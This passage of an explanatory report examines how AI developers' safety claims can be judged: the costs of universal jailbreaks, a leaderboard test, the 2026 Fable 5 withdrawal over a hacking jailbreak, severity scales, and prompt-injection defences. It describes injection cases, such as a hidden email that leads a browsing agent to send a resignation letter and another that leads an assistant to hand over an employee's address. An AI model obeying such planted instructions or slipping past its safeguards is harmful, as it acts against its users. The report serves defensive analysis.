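The $58 is the total spent on testing Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success. That cost depends on the price of each attempt, the number of candidates tried and the number of requests needed to confirm that one works reliably. They raised the estimate when the successful candidates were near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer distinct ways in. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was between $102 and $206 in the four domains where they had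 found universal jailbreaks. An attacker who skipped the quick first check would spend $719 to $954.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the attacker works, but the models ranked in the same order under every assumption the team tried. The amounts also leave out the attacker's time and the work of building FAR.AI's tools. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

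The $14,200 figure is a minimum, because the team found no universal jailbreak in the two strongest models. By the rule of three, up to about three in 1,000 random candidates might still work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 before finding one. The true cost could be far higher, or there might be no universal jailbreak for this method to find. Testing more candidates without a success would have raised the minimum even if the models were the same.

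Expertise made more difference than money for the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 6% of the random candidates were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those one experienced tester built from the same techniques. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A new version can also improve in one domain and not in others. The expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A claim by the developer that jailbreaks were solved would have had some support in biology and none in the other domains.

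### Why FAR.AI calls its standard a floor

The team turned these tests into a Minimal Standard, which requires that none of the listed techniques, alone or in combination, reliably gets a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model that passes has withstood the listed techniques but may still be vulnerable to others. If a model fails, people can break it with widely available techniques that other companies' defences already stop.

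The leaderboard's most important omission is adaptive attacks, which repeatedly try a prompt on the model and adjust it according to the result. Timm and colleagues explain that these attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models but would have cost too much to run on this scale. The leaderboard is therefore a much larger and more varied version of the fixed list that Nasr and colleagues warn about. Failing it is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but passing it is little evidence that a model would withstand an attacker who keeps adjusting the prompt.

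The automatic grader also made the test more lenient than it looks. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the grader had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed the same share everywhere, a jailbreak would have had to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold and count. The grader rarely mistook a failed jailbreak for a successful one, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. For the two strongest developers, the checked responses came from earlier models and contained no real jailbreaks, so the grader's miss rate on their models is unknown. The team also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

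Tests of the same models a month earlier gave less comforting results. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran four families of automated attack on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. This is compatible with FAR.AI's finding, because many separate attacks can succeed against a model even if no single jailbreak works on three-quarters of the requests about weapons or hacking.

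GPT-5.6 Sol had just passed FAR.AI's leaderboard test when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that researchers had found a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave heads FAR.AI and is one of the leaderboard's authors. He and Barton-Cooper sensibly don't describe the method, so outsiders can't compare its cost with the leaderboard's minimum. Their report is credible because the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in the same model before its launch.

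### Results that stay private

Unless a developer publishes the results of its bounty programme, a lack of known jailbreaks is weak evidence that its safeguard works, because the public may never learn about many successful attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed without its consent. The companies also grade the submissions themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A developer has good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but it could publish the number of people who tried, the hours they spent and the number who succeeded without revealing any method.

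Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* regularly reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using attacks from public competitions. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. These rates are useful for comparing models, but an attacker who adapts might need far fewer attempts.

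### When a costly search is enough

An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. If someone spends $14,200 on the search and shares the result with 1,000 people, the search costs about $14 per person. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that an industry body's proposed severity scale grades jailbreaks partly on how easily people can deploy them.

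The harm a jailbreak does depends on how long it keeps working. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge, but says that in real use it could watch for people who repeatedly trigger them, investigate and update the defence. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts gives the developer more chances to notice than one who needs ten. The effort an attack takes therefore matters in a way that a success rate alone doesn't measure, at least for models that run on the developer's own computers. A developer that reports how many hours its testers needed should also report how quickly it has detected and blocked jailbreaks in real use.

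## How should the severity of the remaining failures count?

A wrong film release date and a wrong drug dose count equally in a failure rate. To decide which failures to fix first, or whether the remaining ones are tolerable, developers also need to estimate how much harm each kind does. People can disagree sharply about that estimate. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company considered minor.

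### Adding up the expected harm

The expected harm from a system over a year is a sum over all its kinds of failure:

expected harm = Σ (failure rate × exposure × harm per failure)

Exposure is the number of occasions in the year when that kind of failure could happen. The formula from Pan and colleagues in the first section gives the risk of a single use. Including exposure turns that into a yearly total, and listing the kinds of failure separately shows which ones cause the harm.

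Suppose a pharmacy chain is choosing between two models to answer customers' questions. It expects 900,000 general questions a year, where a typical mistake is a wrong detail about packaging, and 100,000 questions about doses. The chain counts a packaging mistake as one point of harm and a wrong dose as 1,000 points.

| | Questions a year | Points per mistake | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
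| General questions | 900,000 | 1 | 9,000 mistakes (1%) | 36,000 mistakes (4%) |
| Dose questions | 100,000 | 1,000 | 200 mistakes (0.2%) | 20 mistakes (0.02%) |
| All mistakes | | | 9,200 | 36,020 |
| Expected harm in points | | | 209,000 | 56,000 |

Model B makes almost four times as many mistakes as Model A but does about a quarter of the harm. A buyer who compared only overall error rates, 0.9% for Model A and 3.6% for Model B, would choose Model A, even though it does more harm.

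That conclusion depends on the 1,000 points, which somebody at the pharmacy had to choose. If a wrong dose were less than 150 times as bad as a packaging mistake, Model A would be safer. The true figure is hard to find, because most wrong doses probably do little damage and a few kill, and a developer seldom learns what a customer did after reading an answer. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a 2026 paper, suggests a more disciplined way to make such estimates. Its case study covers AI-assisted phishing, in which criminals trick people with fake messages. It breaks the risk into variables that can be measured separately, then combines them into an overall estimate. The result is still uncertain, but experts who disagree about it can identify which variable they disagree about.

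Rare catastrophes cause a worse problem, because they can outweigh everything else in the sum and also be the hardest failures to measure by testing. Suppose Model B also tells one customer in a million to take a fatal combination of two drugs, and the pharmacy counts a death as a million points. With a million questions a year, that adds a million points, about 18 times the harm from all the model's other mistakes. By the rule of three, the pharmacy would need about three million trials without this failure to rule out such a rate. A test of 3,000 trials without it could not rule out 1,000 deaths a year.

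The pharmacy could set a separate limit for each grade of harm, so that fewer packaging mistakes can't compensate for an extra death. The choice of points then matters less, but the pharmacy still has to show that the model meets the strictest limit.

### Wrong answers that could cost someone a vote

Hallucination tests usually count all false statements equally. Gardner's election results are a partial exception, because the researchers counted the answers about how to vote that could mislead someone (5.9%) separately from those with a wrong or outdated fact (13.9%).

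If every misleading answer was also wrong, about 42% of the wrong answers were misleading. A developer could then cut its error rate by more than half by correcting only the wrong answers that weren't misleading, which would protect no additional voters. Correcting only the misleading answers would lower the error rate by less but could do far more good.

Two grades of severity are still coarse. Giving a registration deadline as a day too early may cause some inconvenience, while giving it as a day too late can keep someone from voting. Judging that an answer could mislead people also doesn't measure how many acted on it.

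The harm from a jailbreak depends on what an attacker could have done without it. A model that reveals a hacking method adds little danger if a free tool already provides it. The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether to judge a jailbreak by the help it had given or by what it suggested about the next jailbreak.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. A small group of trusted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had safety classifiers meant to block access to those hacking abilities. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5.

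Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

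Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the government's evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow, consisting essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued against recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, saying that the same standard applied to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

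Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company examined Amazon's evidence more closely, it found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. In terms of the formula, the jailbreak added almost no harm per failure. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also notes that, by all accounts, the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

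The government said less in public about its reasons. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, mentions White House concern about China's access. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to dangerous capabilities were imminent.

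If that was their reasoning, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models only partly addressed it. The comparison showed that this particular output was harmless, but none of the weaker models had safeguards holding back abilities like Mythos 5's. When a model has dangerous abilities, a small gap in its safeguards can be more worrying than a large gap in a harmless model's.

Anthropic's reply to this worry was that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and it made Fable 5's larger than any before. A jailbreak can get a request inside the margin past the classifiers without coming close to getting a dangerous one through. Anthropic said the Amazon technique was of this kind, and its testers had found no universal jailbreak before launch. This makes a narrow bypass weaker evidence of a coming disaster than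 it might seem. But neither side published an estimate of how likely the disaster was, which was the number they most needed to compare.

### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic trained another classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but his statement gave other developers no standard to meet. According to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a letter from Lutnick reportedly said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to notify the government of malicious activity. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush,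 welcomed the models' return but said the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as quoted by CyberScoop.

The evidence supports a repair claim. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The company didn't publish how many attempts that figure is based on. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That praise doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

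The evidence doesn't support a claim about jailbreaks in general, and Anthropic didn't make one. It wrote that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible and that it expected people to find more jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the prompt and doesn't remove the capability, so Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The classifier passes requests it recognises to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 identified the same vulnerabilities, so some users may get much the same answer.

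News coverage soon made the repair sound broader than it was. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a system that blocks "jailbreak attempts with high accuracy", although Anthropic's figure covered only one technique. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%. If the system blocked exactly 99% of attempts, an attacker would succeed ten times as often as at 99.9%.

Anthropic acknowledged that the repair, a new classifier, would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Those blocks should count too, because a programmer who can't get help fixing a flaw may leave it for an attacker to find.

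How much over-refusal is acceptable depends on the harm it prevents. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic said the new version would still generally catch harmful requests but didn't give a miss rate. Readers can therefore see how much the update helped students and patients, but they can't calculate its effect on expected harm.

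Checking who is asking can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals who qualify, with fewer blocks than the public gets. The company's generally available models still blocked most cybersecurity work in October. Writing an exploit for a vetted tester carries less expected harm than writing the same exploit for an anonymous account.

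### Anthropic's severity scale

During the Fable 5 dispute, there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and had published an early version by July 4, when Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

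An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
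- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill in prompting someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

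The scale is a rough version of the expected-harm calculation for one technique. Capability gain and breadth describe how much damage an attacker could do, while the other two axes affect how many attackers are likely to try and succeed. The scale adds the scores, although the formula multiplies. This makes some sense if each step on the scale means several times more harm, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

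Judgement may be used to raise the provisional level but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it. A jailbreak may have revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It may exploit something fundamental that will take a long time to fix. Or it may combine with other unfixed jailbreaks to create a much greater risk.

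Based on Anthropic's own findings, the Amazon technique would probably have scored zero for capability gain, making it CJS-0. Under the scale alone, it would have been a low priority for repair. Officials who feared what might come next could have argued for a higher level, since an assessor may raise the score when the axes seem to underestimate the risk. But they would have had to explain why, which would have made the disagreement explicit.

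### Why Log4Shell can score both ten and zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, a Java software library. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, the flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system, and an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone repairing the model. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a powerful weapon. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

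Log4Shell still scores 10, the maximum, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. CVSS measures how bad the flaw is in a system that still has it, while Anthropic's scale measures how much an attacker gains from a model that can find it, so the two results don't conflict.

The scales also handle time differently. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* sorts a flaw's qualities into a Base group for those that stay constant over time and across users, a Threat group for those that change over time, and an Environmental group for those particular to one user's systems. A security team can therefore see whether a score fell because the threat changed or because its own systems were less exposed. Anthropic's scale counts changes in the outside world under capability gain, where they can bring the whole score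 to zero.

CVSS scores also rest on judgement. To set them for version 4.0, its designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups' severity. This is better than an informal opinion because everyone uses the same comparison.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes a common scale but warns against letting a severity score alone decide what to fix. It cites research which found that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity was no better than choosing at random. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can reduce risk by the same amount with an eighth of the repair work. In the expected-harm formula, CVSS mostly informs harm per failure and EPSS the failure rate, so it isn't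 surprising that either one alone gives poor priorities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a method that also considers the circumstances.

The same criticism applies to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems without supervision. The same technique might work on both, but with very different consequences. Anthropic's axes describe the technique and what it unlocks, but not what the model can reach, which is left to each customer to consider. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations won't, because most didn't with CVSS.

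### When a developer grades its own failures

Even with a severity scale, someone has to decide who assigns the scores. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it and published screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic concluded some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information available in public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but it had a product to defend, and it decided both what counted as a jailbreak and whether this one met the definition.

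Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate how severe failures are, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, and the two write that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity. Companies also use different criteria, so one may give its top rating to a jailbreak that another barely notices.

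The rule against lowering a score prevents a manager from overruling the assessor's arithmetic, but it doesn't stop the assessor from choosing low scores at the start. This matters most for capability gain, since a zero on that axis ends the assessment. An assessor who compares the jailbroken model with a long list of other tools is more likely to find one that can do the same thing, and so to score capability gain as zero.

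A published scale still makes self-grading easier to challenge. If a company claims that weaker models can match the results of a jailbreak, an outsider with the evidence can test that claim on those models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale for this kind of reason and want other developers to join in, covering biological and other catastrophic risks as well as hacking. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company would need its leadership's approval to override the expert, and the override would appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to receive reports and grade them all by one standard.

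Resilient Cyber likewise doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies it grades. It would prefer an owner such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its author is a founding member of that scoring project, so he isn't neutral about who should own the scale, but the objection to self-grading doesn't depend on his preferred alternative.

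By November, the work had moved at least partly beyond Anthropic. The industry scale that Ferreira describes comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and is modeled on CVSS. It grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared scale should make it harder for each company to choose convenient criteria, but it doesn't make the graders independent, because the forum's members develop the models.

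### When the baseline moves

An unfixed jailbreak can drop off the list of serious problems even when the assessor is honest. Suppose a jailbreak unlocks a method of breaking into company networks that no other public model can provide. Six months later, three rival models can provide it. The jailbreak still works, but its capability gain over other public models has fallen to zero.

A good argument for letting the score fall is that blocking the method in one model now would prevent few attacks, because attackers could use another model, and would also hinder people trying to defend their networks. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to finding vulnerabilities. It tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and generally wants to let it find the rest so that defenders can repair them.

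Judging failures by how much they add to what attackers can already do is difficult, because AI developers themselves move that baseline. If each new model lets attackers do 10% more than the best model already available, then after ten releases they can do about 2.6 times as much as at the start (1.1<sup>10</sup>), although no assessor ever recorded a gain of more than 10%. Two companies with equally weak safeguards could also each cite the other's model as proof that its own jailbreaks add nothing. Each would be right that fixing its model alone wouldn't help, but fixing both might prevent real attacks.

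Developers could keep the benefits of a moving baseline by recording two scores, much as CVSS separates a flaw's constant qualities from its changing ones. The first would measure the harm that the unlocked capability can do, and would change only if the developer's understanding of that harm changed. The second would measure what the jailbreak adds to the tools available today. Developers should separately record whether the jailbreak still works, so that customers can distinguish one that has been blocked from one that still works but adds less to the tools now available.

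## If prompt injection cannot be eliminated, what would be good enough?

A developer that can't stop every prompt injection may still be able to make most of the successful ones harmless. An injection does its damage through the agent's own actions, such as sending email or spending money, and the developer decides which actions the agent can take. Restricting those actions usually limits what the agent can do for its user. The developer has no such control after a jailbreak, once the model has given someone instructions for a weapon.

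### Why the model can't tell instructions from data

Instructions and data reach a model as one stream of text, so a sentence in an email can influence the model's output just as the user's request does. Developers put markers around emails and train the model to give the user's request priority, but the markers are more text in the same stream. Training makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in an email, but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

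Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because they keep commands and data apart. David C, who compared SQL injection with prompt injection for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, notes that other old security flaws have similar fixes. For example, some ARM processors tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the separation. He describes the current defences for language models as attempts to overlay a distinction between commands and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

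David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will remain confusable. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can direct every tool the model can use, and ask how bad the worst result would be. His argument is about how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a model that keeps instructions and data apart.

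SQL injection took a long time to become rare, even though a fix was available. People first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010 because few database-backed websites were protected against it. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

### OpenAI's comparison with scams

Two weeks after David C's article, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like online scams. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. To find the agent's weaknesses, OpenAI trained another model to attack it. The attacking model proposes hidden text, tests it in a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act, then revises the text and tries again.

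One attack it found was an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the agent now notices this injection and asks the user what to do. This result supports a repair claim. OpenAI claimed only that repeating the process could keep reducing the risk.

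The Decoder calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, and people can learn to be more careful, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness that the developer has to fix. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do. OpenAI's own advice partly supports this criticism, because it asks users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check its confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. Supervising an agent this closely reduces the time it saves.

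The comparison also understates how far one attack can spread. A scam that fools one person may not fool the next, but a hidden instruction on a public web page could work on every copy of an agent that reads it.

Some security researchers doubt that finding and patching attacks is enough. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido, who says this work can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". Eriksen wants much clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

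### How often injections still succeed

Models have become much harder to attack with prompt injection, though how much harder depends on the task and the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The figures below are for Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.8, both with step-by-step reasoning and Anthropic's extra safeguards turned on.

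| Task | Tries per scenario | Mythos 5: successful attempts | Mythos 5: scenarios broken | Opus 4.8: successful attempts | Opus 4.8: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 6.5% | 25 of 129 | 0.5% | 5 of 129 |
| Browsing, updated safeguards | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

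In the coding test, attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded about a fifth as often as attempts on Opus 4.8, but the number of broken scenarios fell by only about a quarter. Broken scenarios averaged about 11 successful attempts on Opus 4.8 and three on Mythos 5. The share of attempts that succeed matters more to an attacker who sends one malicious email to each of thousands of targets, while the number of broken scenarios matters more to one who can keep trying against a single target.

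A newer model can be less safe than an older one. Mythos Preview, released before Mythos 5, resisted all 8,000 attempts in the coding test. In the browsing test, Mythos 5 with its existing safeguards did much worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic then developed the updated safeguards, which stopped every attack on Mythos 5, and planned to add them to its products. But it developed them in response to failures in the same 129 scenarios, so this result is weaker evidence than stopping every attack in new scenarios would be. Even if the safeguards stopped every attack in 129 new, randomly chosen scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the share of scenarios where an attack succeeds would be 2.3%.

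In some ways, the tests made attacks easier than they would be in practice. The attacking program for the coding test had practised on the same scenarios. A real attacker rarely knows exactly how a company has set up its agent, and risks detection with each attempt. But the program had practised against earlier models, and an attacker who adapted to Mythos 5 might do better.

The security company Gray Swan tested the same models on an external benchmark, using attacks that had worked on several models in a public competition. With one try, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. With 100 tries, they succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5, 6.1% against Mythos Preview and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. The rounded single-try figures don't show this twofold difference between the best and worst models. Anthropic reports that its models have scored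 close to the best possible on this benchmark for several releases, and that it hasn't found a good replacement for comparing different companies' models.

Developers say their later models resist prompt injection better, but these comparisons don't show customers how often attacks still succeed. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Claude Opus 5, released in July, "our least prompt injectable model yet". *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's next system card, also notes an improvement. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

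A high score can also come from an easier test. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message, and 97.13% robust to indirect injections, which are hidden in outside material. Only indirect injections count as prompt injection in this report, and they are the ones that matter for an agent reading a stranger's email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for the previous generation. The security firm NeuralTrust adds that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known attacks through connected services, but 0.910 on a harder test involving search and other tools.

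Nobody can compare the 97.13% with Anthropic's figures without knowing how many tries the attackers had. If 97.13% is the share of single, independent attempts that GPT-6 Sol resisted, an attacker would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 95% chance in 100. The Decoder also left out the number of tries when it criticized Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, writing that targeted attacks succeeded more than three times out of ten.

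Harder tests keep finding failures that other tests missed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor believes *FrontierBreach* is the only benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company works in AI security, so it benefits when models look vulnerable.

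### Limiting what a successful injection can do

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues for designing agents so that an attack does limited damage even when it succeeds. Its example is an email, reported by security researchers in 2025, that looked like an ordinary message about a company restructuring. It included instructions for the reader's AI assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one particular user request. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably miss it, because the filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context.

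OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds. This is a better use of the comparison with scams, because it makes the employer responsible for limiting the damage.

In OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent (a source) and an ability of the agent's that the attacker can use to do harm (a sink). For an email assistant, any incoming message can be a source, and the ability to send messages is a sink. A developer can remove the sink by letting the assistant write drafts but not send them. The developer can also separate the source from the sink, for instance by having one model read emails from strangers without access to tools, while another model uses the tools without seeing those emails. The separation fails if the first model's summary is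 passed directly to the second as ordinary text, because the summary can contain the attacker's instructions.

User confirmation leaves the agent able to take a risky action but requires a person to approve it first. ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard tries to detect when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. Safe Url checks the outgoing information, so it can work regardless of how the attacker manipulated the model, but it still has to recognise that information.

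People also make mistakes when approving an agent's actions. Most users would notice a resignation letter addressed to their chief executive, but fewer would notice a routine-looking report going to an address one letter different from a colleague's, especially if the agent asked for approval 50 times a day. Developers can help by having the agent ask only about actions that matter and show exactly what it will send and to whom.

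Responding quickly once an attack is discovered limits how many more people it reaches. OpenAI uses attacks from its own tests and from real use to improve training and other safeguards, but its post on Atlas doesn't state how long a typical repair takes. Repair time matters a great deal when one hidden instruction can work on many users. David C recommends recording what the model reads and which tools it tries to use. Attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal it early.

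### A guarantee and what it costs

A few designs make guarantees about an agent that hold whatever text an attacker writes. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company can't open the company's files or send messages from its account, so the assistant can't do either while it handles the stranger's email. If ordinary software enforces the rule, the guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

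The rule prevents a lot of useful work. An employee couldn't ask the assistant to read a customer's question and reply with the customer's latest invoice, because the assistant would need the customer's message and the company's records at the same time.

David C also points to a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. Their design, CaMeL, allows more of this work. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Dana the document she requested in her last email. One model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program that finds Dana's email, gets the document's name from it, finds the document and sends it to Dana. A second model reads the email to extract the name, but it can't use any tools. Hidden text in the email can't add a step to the program. It could still supply the name of the wrong document, so the system also tracks where each piece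 of data came from and checks whether Dana is allowed to see the document before sending it.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. The difference is modest on average, but it falls on particular kinds of request. For example, an agent can't make a fixed plan for "Do whatever Dana asks in her email", because the steps depend on what the email says. The guarantee also depends on somebody writing sensible rules about who may see what.

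### Would a contained email assistant deserve the word "solved"?

Suppose an assistant reads an accounting firm's mailbox, and 100 emails a year contain hidden instructions to forward clients' tax documents to an outsider. Each injection has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, close to the rates for Mythos 5 in the coding and computer tests. Suppose also that if staff have to approve every message the assistant sends, they wrongly approve one in 20 of the malicious ones. The assistant's developer supplies 10,000 such firms.

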